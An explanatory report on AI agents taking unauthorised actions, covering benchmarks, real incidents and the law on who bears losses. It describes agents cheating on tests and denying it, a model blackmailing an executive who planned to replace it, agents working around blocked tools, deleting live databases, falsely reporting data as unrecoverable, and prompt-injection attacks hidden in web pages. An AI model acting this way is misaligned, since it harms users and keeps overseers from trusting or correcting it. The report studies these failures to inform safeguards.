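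Warnings in the agents' standing instructions helped to different degrees. When the researchers told the agents to pause and reflect before each step, Claude Opus 4's rate of undesirable intentions fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 84.4% to 44.4%. But some agents recognised a danger and went ahead anyway. In the confidential-files task, o4-mini wrote that full access was insecure, recommended restricting it to the owner, and then typed the insecure command.

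A newer test avoids the objection that the requests are odd. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) took 40 OSWorld tasks that its agent could already complete and made 45 new versions, changing only the simulated computer and not the request. For example, a version might add a protected setting, or a file that a careless edit would overwrite. Every version could still be completed safely, though the unsafe way was often quicker. The agent completed 28 versions safely and 17 unsafely. A check for only the requested result would have passed all 45.

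### Breaking a stated limit

In these tests the agent had to work out the limit for itself. ST-WebAgentBench, from 2024, states the limits explicitly. The agent does office work on copies of business websites, such as updating a customer's record, under written rules that might require the user's consent before a deletion. The benchmark's main measure is called completion under policy:

completion under policy = (c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + c_Np_N) / N

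Here cᵢ is 1 if the agent completes task i, and pᵢ is 1 if it breaks none of that task's rules; otherwise each is 0. An agent that completed 60 of 100 tasks but broke a rule in 20 of those 60 would score 40%. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the agent must meet the conditions I and keep to the authorised actions 𝒜 as well as reach the goal G. On average, the three agents in the original study scored less than two thirds of their ordinary completion rate. Those agents are old, and Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models they tested broke far fewer customer-service rules.

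A plain prohibition doesn't always work either. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises that each required finding a hidden piece of text. Without a warning, models passed 41.5% of the exercises, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Models passed only 26.1% of the exercises honestly.

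Kouremetis then told the models to solve the exercises legitimately, and in a third condition listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and an instruction made four models cheat more often. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Listing forbidden actions may therefore lead an agent to replace one shortcut with another that does more harm.

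Agents don't reliably admit it when they break rules. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures cheating on more ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The tracker counts this as cheating, along with tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. It runs each model several times on each of 25 scenarios, and the model's score is the average share of runs in which it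 cheated.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences near the top are small and uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of only one of the 25 scenarios would score 0.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise. Someone choosing an agent to work on shared files could reduce the risk more by changing models than by adding a warning.

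Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Somebody else misleads the agent

The model receives the user's request and whatever the agent has just read as one text, so it has to work out which parts are instructions and which are information. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic failure as a collapse of the boundary between instructions and content. Prompt injection exploits this failure by placing text in a web page, email or file that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

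To measure this, a tester gives the agent an innocent job, such as summarising a mailbox, and plants hostile text in something the agent will read. The attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wants, for instance by sending out private data. The success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test developed by Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

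If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeded. The lower figure suggests that almost every attack fails in some situations, while a few attempts are enough in others. An average can therefore hide that most of the danger lies in a few kinds of task.

Current models still vary widely in how easily attackers can mislead them. Faisal reports that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, while Google's newest Gemini models were among the hardest to mislead. Google's models did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's on cheating, so how well a model resists attackers seems partly separate from how well it restrains itself when pursuing the user's goal.

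Gray Swan also runs competitions in which people try to make models misbehave, using prompt injections and disguised requests for harmful help. In its November 2026 competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron. Even 0.3% could be useful to a fraudster, because a single page read by 1,000 agents would mislead about three of them.

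Since no model resists every attack, the harness has to limit what a misled agent can do. An agent that has no access to the user's bank account can't empty it, whatever a web page persuades it to try. An approval step outside the model also offers some protection if it shows the person the true recipient and amount.

### What length adds

Most of these experiments are short. Long tasks add the risk that a summary will omit one of the user's limits, such as the £60 in the ticket example. If each summary has a 95% chance of preserving the limit, the chance that it survives ten summaries is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

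Models can also lose track of requirements that remain in the text. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. The average performance of 15 models fell by 39%. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, performance returned almost to its original level, so the wording of the pieces hadn't caused the drop. Repeating the earlier requirements at every turn recovered part of the loss.

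The experiment measured the quality of answers, not unauthorised actions, and involved no summaries. It is still a good reason to restate a user's limits just before the agent acts. Such a reminder might have helped the shopping agent that put a "renewed" item in the cart.

An agent can also drift from its goal. Chen and colleagues call this a loss of coherence, meaning that the agent's actions stop following from one consistent understanding of the goal and the plan. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested for drift by having models trade shares in a simulation. Each model received a goal at the start, then faced pressure from the environment to pursue a competing one. The best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift increased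 as the text grew longer and the models became more likely to continue patterns in it.

A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), found that newer models largely resisted the same kind of pressure. But when the researchers started them partway through a run in which a weaker agent had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Similarly, in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a record full of errors led to more errors.

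Cheating can spread the same way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on problems and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Vaid controlled what the record contained and how it labelled each submission, so the results show cause and effect.

In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when they had an empty record and a notice that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty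 record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Developers increasingly divide long projects among many agents that read each other's work. These results suggest that the harness should remove a cheat from the shared record, because even a note that the cheat failed shows other agents how to do it.

### Getting the agent to stop and ask

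Developers have two broad ways to make an agent pause before it buys, sends or deletes something. They can train the model to ask, by rewarding runs in which it stops before a consequential action and penalising those in which it goes ahead, or they can have the harness intercept the action. OpenAI uses both for its Dots. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a Dot may do by itself and can add their own rules, and a separate check runs before it acts.

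OpenAI trained its Operator agent to ask for confirmation before risky actions. The Operator system card, a safety document from January 2025, reports a test of this on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Operator asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. That may be good enough for an occasional purchase, but in a run with ten such actions, the chance of asking every time would be 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, if the misses were independent.

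An agent could score 100% on that measure by asking before every click, so a useful test also has to count needless stops. In March 2026 Anthropic published rates for both kinds of error for an automatic check in its coding agent, Claude Code. The check reads each proposed action and blocks those that go beyond what the user authorised. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached.

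Because agents take so many actions, even a 0.4% error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose one action in a thousand is unauthorised. Out of 10,000 actions, the check would catch about eight of the ten unauthorised ones and wrongly stop about 40 authorised ones, so only one alarm in six would be real. Users who saw every alarm would soon learn that most are false, which would encourage the reflex approval that Meta's executives described.

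A check can also judge single actions well and still fail to keep a whole task safe. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had models classify 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The best model was right 79.9% of the time, but did substantially worse on actions from the altered OSWorld tasks. When it supervised the agent on those 45 tasks, unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15, and safe ones stayed at 28.

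A fixed rule is more dependable when the harness can recognise the action with certainty. OpenAI's wallet requires the user's approval for every purchase, so it doesn't rely on the model to decide whether a purchase is important. No rule that simple covers deletions, because the same command can remove a temporary file or the only copy of an experiment.

An agent also has to accept a refusal, because one that tries to get around a blocked action could make a good check useless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tests for whether the model respects an automatic reviewer and whether it respects warnings.

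### Models that recognise a test

All these results come from tests, and an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025 suggests that agents may behave differently in real use. Claude Opus 4 ran as an email agent in a fictional company, learned that an executive planned to replace it, and found compromising information about that executive. Anthropic asked it to say whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test.

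This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the restraint, because the model might have described a situation as real after deciding how to act. Anthropic's later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence. When researchers suppressed patterns inside the model associated with recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A low rate of misbehaviour in a safety test may therefore be partly due to the model recognising the test.

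Recognizing a test could also push the rate up, because a model that has correctly concluded that a company is imaginary might treat an attack on it as harmless. The bias can run either way, so developers can't assume that real use will be worse than the test by some fixed amount. Testing on copies of ordinary work, with no obvious temptation, should reduce the problem, but finding rare failures then takes far more runs.

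OpenAI's system card also examines what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about its evaluation as well as the task, during both training and evaluations. A model that learns during training to behave well only when it detects a scorer would be especially hard to assess later.

### Has greater ability brought greater restraint?

Newer models sometimes cheat less than older ones. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model does far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent that understands a task better may also see more clearly why a shortcut defeats the task's purpose, and one that can do the work honestly has less to gain by cheating.

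But there are clear exceptions. GPT-5 was much more capable than GPT-4.1, yet showed blind goal-directedness about equally often. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of its time, cheated an unusual amount. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports tests in which models had only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, but could also attack software outside the permitted targets. GPT-6 Astra made these unsanctioned attacks more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or GPT-5.5.

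The institute ran that test before GPT-6 Astra's public release. Another language model simulated every result so that nothing real could be harmed. The institute also switched off the filters that normally block such activity, to see what GPT-6 Astra would attempt without them. The rate in the released product should therefore be lower.

GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. It is a newer model doing more ordinary work than the one the institute tested, so the results don't conflict, but they aren't interchangeable. The 0.8% is somewhat reassuring for a company that wants an agent to tidy shared folders, but the institute's result is more relevant to a company that plans to give an agent security tools and an internet connection.

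## Incident reports: purchases, deletions and other unwanted actions

Outside of experiments, agents have ordered groceries nobody asked for, given away cryptocurrency valued at a quarter of a million dollars, and deleted a company's database. The better-documented cases have four main causes: the agent misread what it was allowed to do, it lost track of information it had earlier, it had more access than the task needed, or somebody misled it. Incident reports are good evidence that agents fail in these ways in real use and of the damage a failure can do, but they are very poor evidence of how often agents fail.

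### Misreading what the user allowed

In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. In less than ten minutes, the agent bought a dozen and paid for delivery, spending $31.43 in total. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, Fowler had asked only for a price comparison. OpenAI had promised that Operator would ask for confirmation before a purchase. The company acknowledged that this safeguard had failed and committed to improving it.

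OpenAI's Operator treated a request to look for eggs as permission to buy them, and it paid without asking the user to confirm. A confirmation request should have caught the misreading, but Operator relied on the same model to do the shopping and to recognize when it was about to spend money. In OpenAI's own test, Operator had failed to ask for confirmation in 8% of the cases where it should have, so some unwanted purchases were to be expected.

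A gap in an AI agent's instructions led to a false police tip in 2026. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page did not describe the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty.

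Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the instructions from Anthropic's account of the incident. The model was told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it was not told to avoid submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of, while an instruction to leave every site as the agent found it would also have covered the tip form.

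The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective wasted time on it. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the agent sent it, and called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file and used it to copy the script's own code. It then exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the agency's fee. In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get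 around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic attributes most of this to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. "Misreading" understates some of this behaviour, because a fee is a fairly clear sign that the owner doesn't offer free access. The behaviour resembles the blind goal-directedness that Shayegani and colleagues deliberately provoked, but no researcher had designed these tasks to provoke it.

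Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact and, as far as it knows, involved no customer data. It has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It also built a tool that blocked all the described cases in a test, though the test was easy to pass because the tool's builders already knew what those cases looked like.

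### Losing track of a balance or an instruction

Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, launched a cryptocurrency trading agent called Lobstar Wilde on 21 February 2026 to turn $50,000 into $1 million. In his announcement, quoted by the cryptocurrency news site HODL FM, Pash wrote that the agent had its own wallet and added, "Told him make no mistakes".

Within about three days, a stranger on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $310 in cryptocurrency, for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent tried to send a similar value in a joke currency named after the agent, but sent everything it held, about 5% of all the tokens in existence.

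News sites disagree about what the tokens were worth and why the agent sent them:

| | Value at the time | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| PANews' *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde may have "gifted" $250,000* (2026) | about $250,000 | The agent misread data from a program interface and sent 52,439,000 tokens instead of 52,439 |
| The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) | about $441,000 | A crash erased the agent's knowledge of its balance, and it took its whole holding for a recent small purchase |

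Multiplying the intended $310 by 1,000 gives $310,000, which is between the two valuations. The second explanation seems more likely to be at least part of the truth. A factor of 1,000 alone would equal the agent's whole balance only by coincidence, whereas an agent that mistook its holding for a small purchase would naturally send all of it. The crash left the wallet files intact, so the agent could still spend money it had lost track of.

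Both valuations overstate the loss, because nobody could have sold that many tokens at the quoted price. The recipient raised about $40,000, though MEXC's *5 Things We Know About the AI Bot* (2026) reports that this came from selling only part of the gift. It also reports that the token's price rose by nearly 190% afterwards, and that some users suspected a publicity stunt. The price rise means the story benefited people who held the token, but it doesn't prove that the story was a stunt.

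In the same month, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, was managing email with OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. Yue had told it to confirm before acting, but the agent lost that instruction. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes how it began deleting the inbox and Yue had to switch off the computer to stop it.

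Yue had first tested the agent on a dummy inbox, where it worked as intended. The real inbox was much larger, and while working through it the agent lost the original instruction to get approval before deleting anything. A short test can't reveal this kind of failure, because the instruction is lost only after the agent has read enough text to push it out of its context. The approval step existed only in that context. If the harness had intercepted every deletion and required Yue's approval, the safeguard would have kept working after the model lost the instruction.

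### More access than the task needed

PocketOS, which makes car rental software, used the coding tool Cursor, running on a Claude model, for system support. In 2026 the agent deleted the company's production data, the live records its customers depended on, in nine seconds. ICAEW reports that the founder, Jeremy Crane, was monitoring the agent but could do nothing. Monitoring is a weak safeguard if an agent can finish the damage before a person has read the command. Preventing this requires either that a person can refuse the command before it runs or that the agent has no login that can delete the data.

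A similar case in July 2025 involved Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. According to posts on X by Jason Lemkin, an investor, the agent deleted an app's live database after he had declared a freeze on changes to the app. The database held records on more than 1,200 business executives. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the database an agent uses for development from the one customers use.

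That separation is a better remedy than a stricter warning. Lemkin's instruction could hardly have been clearer, and the agent could act against it only because its login worked on the live database. Google's coding tool Antigravity had similarly broad access in December 2025, when a photographer in Greece asked it to sort through some files and it wiped an entire drive. The photographer, whom ICAEW identifies only as Tassos M, accepted part of the blame for trusting the tool so much.

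Amazon disputes the cause of an outage that same month. According to ICAEW, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, try to fix a problem by itself. The agent's changes caused a 13-hour disruption to a system for exploring AWS costs. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions attached to an account), "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool".

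Both accounts can be true. An overly broad role explains why the agent's decision could do damage, but not why the agent made that decision. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. To tell whether the agent made an outage more likely, we would need to know how often engineers and agents with equally broad roles cause outages.

A cloud bill from May 2026 shows that an agent's permissions can fail to cover the main risk. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that tried to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise the technology behind the internet's main routes. Its user had asked it to register, connect and index the network. The user had also given it an AWS account key and a deadline of the following week, when the key would expire.

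The agent first asked the network's administrators to register it, because its instructions prevented it from writing code in shared repositories. They told it to read the guide and ask its owner for permission. Although its instructions firmly ruled out writing code there, which is free, the key let it rent computers at its user's expense. The user shut the agent down after 24 hours and faced a bill of $6,531.30. If the whole bill came from those 24 hours, the agent was spending about $270 an hour. A key that could rent only one or two small machines would have limited the loss, whatever the agent did.

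### Misled by other people

Members of DN42 suspected that the agent on their network was going to scan their computers for weaknesses, and Lan Tian reports that they tacitly agreed to waste its tokens and cloud budget. They asked it to calculate how long scanning a block of 2¹²⁰ addresses would take, and made up an opt-out procedure that sent it on pointless searches. One member directed it to a fake blog full of nonsense, which it recognised as a trap. An agent that accepts requests from strangers can spend its user's money on their behalf, much as the agent in Anthropic's office shop gave discounts to customers who asked.

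Criminals do this more carefully. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler documented two prompt-injection campaigns that hid instructions for agents in websites, according to the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*. In the ticket example, a fake booking site might use white text on a white background to tell any AI assistant to pay a £20 "verification fee" to an account before continuing. The user would not see the text, but the harness would pass it to the model with the rest of the page.

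The OECD entry's AI-generated summary mentions unauthorised payments and financial losses but gives no victim or amount. It is reasonable to conclude that attackers are trying this on the open web, not only in Gray Swan's competitions. How much money they have made is much less certain.

### Agents in bank accounts

In October 2026, Axios reported, based on unnamed sources, that major US banks were detecting outside AI agents in customers' accounts (Mills, 2026). Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to take actions the customer had not requested. Bank executives called the situation horrifying.

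The article uses "unauthorised" for two different things. In most of the cases, a customer had given an agent a username and password, which the bank's terms forbid. Mills told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that many cases are simply customers sharing logins with agents the bank hasn't vetted. Those agents are acting within the authority their users gave them, even though the bank objects. An agent that moves money without being asked is much more serious, but the evidence for it is thinner. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

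Banks often can't tell the two apart. An agent that uses a customer's login looks like the customer, and one executive told Mills that the bank struggles to work out whether a user has authorised an agent. That makes the reports of independent action hard to confirm or dismiss, and will complicate any dispute over who must repay a loss.

Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Most banks already allow agents the same read-only access they give budgeting apps, or are moving towards it. An agent with read-only access can still misread a balance or leak it, but it can't transfer money.

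### Most cases needed two failures

Sorting the cases by cause takes some judgment, because in most of them a second weakness let the first mistake do harm:

| Case | Reported damage | Main cause | What let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's eggs | $31.43 | Misread scope | The model had to remember to ask |
| False police tip | A tip marked as spam | Misread scope | The agent could submit forms on live sites |
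| Lobstar Wilde | At least $40,000 | Lost state | No limit on a single transfer |
| OpenClaw and the inbox | Deleted email | Lost state | The approval rule existed only in the context |
| PocketOS | Production data | Excessive access | No effective approval step before deletion |
| Replit | A live database, later restored | Excessive access | The freeze was only an instruction |
| DN42 cloud bill | $6,531.30 | Excessive access | Strangers could give the agent work |
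| AWS outage | 13 hours' disruption | Disputed | A role with too many permissions |
| Hidden web instructions | Payments of unknown size | Deception | The agents could pay |

The last column mostly concerns access and approval, even where the main cause is something else. Users can't ensure that a model never misreads a request or forgets a limit, but they can decide which passwords to give it and how much it can spend. Ian Pay of ICAEW suggests treating agents somewhat like employees, with access controls and separation of duties, so that no single agent can both propose and approve a payment. ICAEW cites a Deloitte survey in which 85% of corporations intended to deploy agents but only 21% had mature policies for managing them.

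### Why incidents can't be turned into a rate

Incident reports usually leave out tasks that agents complete without trouble, such as booking the right train. Lan Tian's account of an agent that went wrong briefly mentions another that had asked to join DN42 two months earlier. The earlier agent filled in the registration correctly but never connected, and no large bill to its user is known. It appears in the account only because the later agent went wrong.

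Frequent incident reports are compatible with a very low failure rate when the number of uneventful runs is unknown. If each of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users had it take one consequential action a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still produce about 900 incidents a year. The true rate could also be far higher, if most failures are too small for anyone to mention.

The public cases are an unrepresentative sample. Fowler is a newspaper columnist, Yue works on AI safety, Pash worked at OpenAI, and Lemkin had a large following online. All of them could easily draw attention to a mistake that another user might have fixed without telling anyone. Companies also disclose selectively, and one that searches its records carefully and publishes the results will look worse than one that never searches. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own website's records for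 almost three months without knowing that an AI had written it.

Incident databases have these problems too, along with others. The AI Incident Database groups similar cases under the first one reported, so a thousand unwanted grocery orders could appear as a single incident. Its entry for Operator is based on one newspaper article and has machine-assigned risk categories. The entry for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016, has 28 reports, which reflects how much the press wrote about it more than how much harm it did.

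Other entries can inflate a count. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises* records unauthorised purchases and deleted data, particularly in Taiwan, but its AI-generated description identifies no company, date or amount. The entry could cover several incidents or duplicate one already in the database. A rising total in such a database could come from more failures, more users, more press coverage or a broader definition of an incident.

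A few reports also include the runs without incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the AI Security Institute's 43 test runs. That is 21%, but with so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The institute had set the model a hacking exercise with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, so the figure is very weak evidence of how often an agent that books travel would take unsanctioned actions.

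Companies with complete records can search them for incidents, but may still miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had got into real outside systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. The scan missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million, and had Claude review those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

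Four in 481 million isn't a failure rate either. Anthropic deliberately searched a broad set of runs, including some without internet access, in which the agent couldn't have broken into any outside system. A useful rate would count only runs in which the agent had both the means and some reason to break in.

An agent's explanation of its own actions is not a substitute for an investigation. A language model asked to explain itself writes a plausible account from the text in front of it, and an apology is a very plausible reply to an angry user. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, and it replied, "I violated every principle I was given". It quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that keeps track of versions of code. That rule doesn't obviously cover deleting a company's database, so the agent may not even have identified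 the right rule.

Checking an agent's account matters during an incident as well as afterwards. If Lemkin had believed the Replit agent's statement that the data was gone, the loss would have been permanent. Server logs, bank records and an attempt to restore the backup are all better evidence than the agent's account.

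## Law and payment rules: who bears the loss?

If an agent buys something its user told it not to buy, the user will often have to pay under current US rules, unless the retailer accepts a return or the card company offers extra protection. New payment protocols can provide proof that the agent broke its instructions, but they don't determine who pays, and for debit cards that proof may not help the user at all.

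### Three accurate records of one purchase

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives a simple case. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. Suppose the shirt costs $28. When the user disputes the charge, each company checks its own records:

| Company | What it can prove | What it can't see |
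|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The order came through the user's account, with valid permission | The instruction not to buy |
| Agent's provider | The user said not to buy | What the retailer and the payment service checked |
| Payment service | It charged the user's card | Whether the task included a purchase |

The retailer accepted the order because of something the user did weeks earlier. Many websites let outside programs into a customer's account through OAuth, a standard that spares the customer from handing over a password. It works like this:

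1. The user connects the agent to the shop and approves a list of permissions, such as viewing the account and placing orders.
2. The shop issues an access token, a piece of data that the agent's provider presents with each later request.
3. Weeks later, the user asks for a shirt search with no purchase. Only the provider receives this instruction.
4. The agent sends an order with the token. The shop checks that the token is genuine, is still valid and covers orders, then accepts.

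Tokens often expire within hours, but a provider can usually renew them without asking the user again. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, can express a narrower permission, such as a single purchase of up to $30, if both companies support it. Read-only permission would also have stopped the order, but the user would then have to grant more access each time they wanted the agent to buy something.

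### If the user paid by debit card

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from bank accounts, limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports such a transfer quickly loses at most $50, and often nothing.

The instruction not to buy is good evidence that the agent lacked authority, but the rest of the definition is harder for the user to meet. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which excludes the agent, so either the user or the provider must have started the transfer. If the user started it, using the agent as a tool, it wasn't unauthorised. If the provider started it, the bank can rely on an exception for transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device",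 meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account.

The regulation's official commentary applies this exception to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. A bank could treat an AI provider the same way. It could also point out that the user received a shirt.

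If the agent paid with a one-time token that the user never held, the user can reply that they never gave anyone an access device. The regulation's drafters weren't thinking of such tokens, and a court could go either way.

Fraud makes it harder to decide whether a payment was authorised. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if a thief got the access device from the consumer by fraud or robbery. But in a prompt injection attack, the thief may never get the card details, because the user's own agent pays. The bank can argue that the user's chosen software made the payment, while the user can argue that a criminal started it.

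### If the user paid by credit card

The federal Truth in Lending Act caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card has neither actual nor apparent authority, and in that respect the test is stricter than the debit rule. A person has apparent authority if the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that person has permission.

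An Alabama appeals court applied this rule to a similar dispute between people in *Martin v. American Express* (1978). Martin lent a credit card to a business associate and set a limit of $500, but the associate ran up about $5,300. The court held that Martin had authorised the use, despite the limit. If courts treat agents like that associate, the user's approval of the shop connection would matter more than the later instruction not to buy.

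A cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept as a billing error. Refusing the parcel or sending it straight back should therefore help, although state law determines what counts as acceptance. The dispute has to reach the card issuer in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. Cardholders have a separate right to raise a complaint about the retailer with the card issuer, but it generally applies only to purchases above $50, so it wouldn't cover a $28 shirt.

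These rules determine what the user owes the bank. If the bank refunds the user, whether the bank can recover the money from the retailer depends on the card network's contracts, and for online purchases it often can.

### Did the user agree to buy the shirt?

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. A shop's checkout software and a shopping agent both seem to fit the definition, so they could form a contract of sale.

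Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effects of some mistakes, such as typing 100 instead of 10, but only if the other side's program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

Section 10 fits the shirt example badly because it covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's program, and here the user's own agent made the error. Most checkouts also give the buyer a chance to correct the order by displaying it before the final click. The user would probably have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely cancels a contract when only one side was mistaken and the other had no reason to know.

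Lawyers disagree about whether to treat an agent as a tool or as something like an employee. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, which makes the user responsible for the result. Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), argue that courts should apply the rules of agency, under which a principal isn't bound by what an agent does without actual or apparent authority. The 1999 act's drafters took the first view but expected that courts might need to reconsider if programs became autonomous.

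In the basic shirt case, both approaches probably bind the user, because the retailer saw a valid token and nothing to suggest a limit. They would give different results if the retailer could see that the user had forbidden a purchase. An employee can't bind the employer beyond limits the shop knows about, so the user wouldn't be bound if the agent were treated like an employee. If the agent were treated as a tool, the user would probably still bear the loss, because people who misuse a tool don't usually get their money back.

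### Returns and refunds in the UK and the EU

British and European consumers have a much simpler remedy. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, whatever the agent's instructions were. They may have to pay return postage. The right doesn't cover train tickets or hotel rooms for particular dates, so it wouldn't help the user whose agent booked the wrong train.

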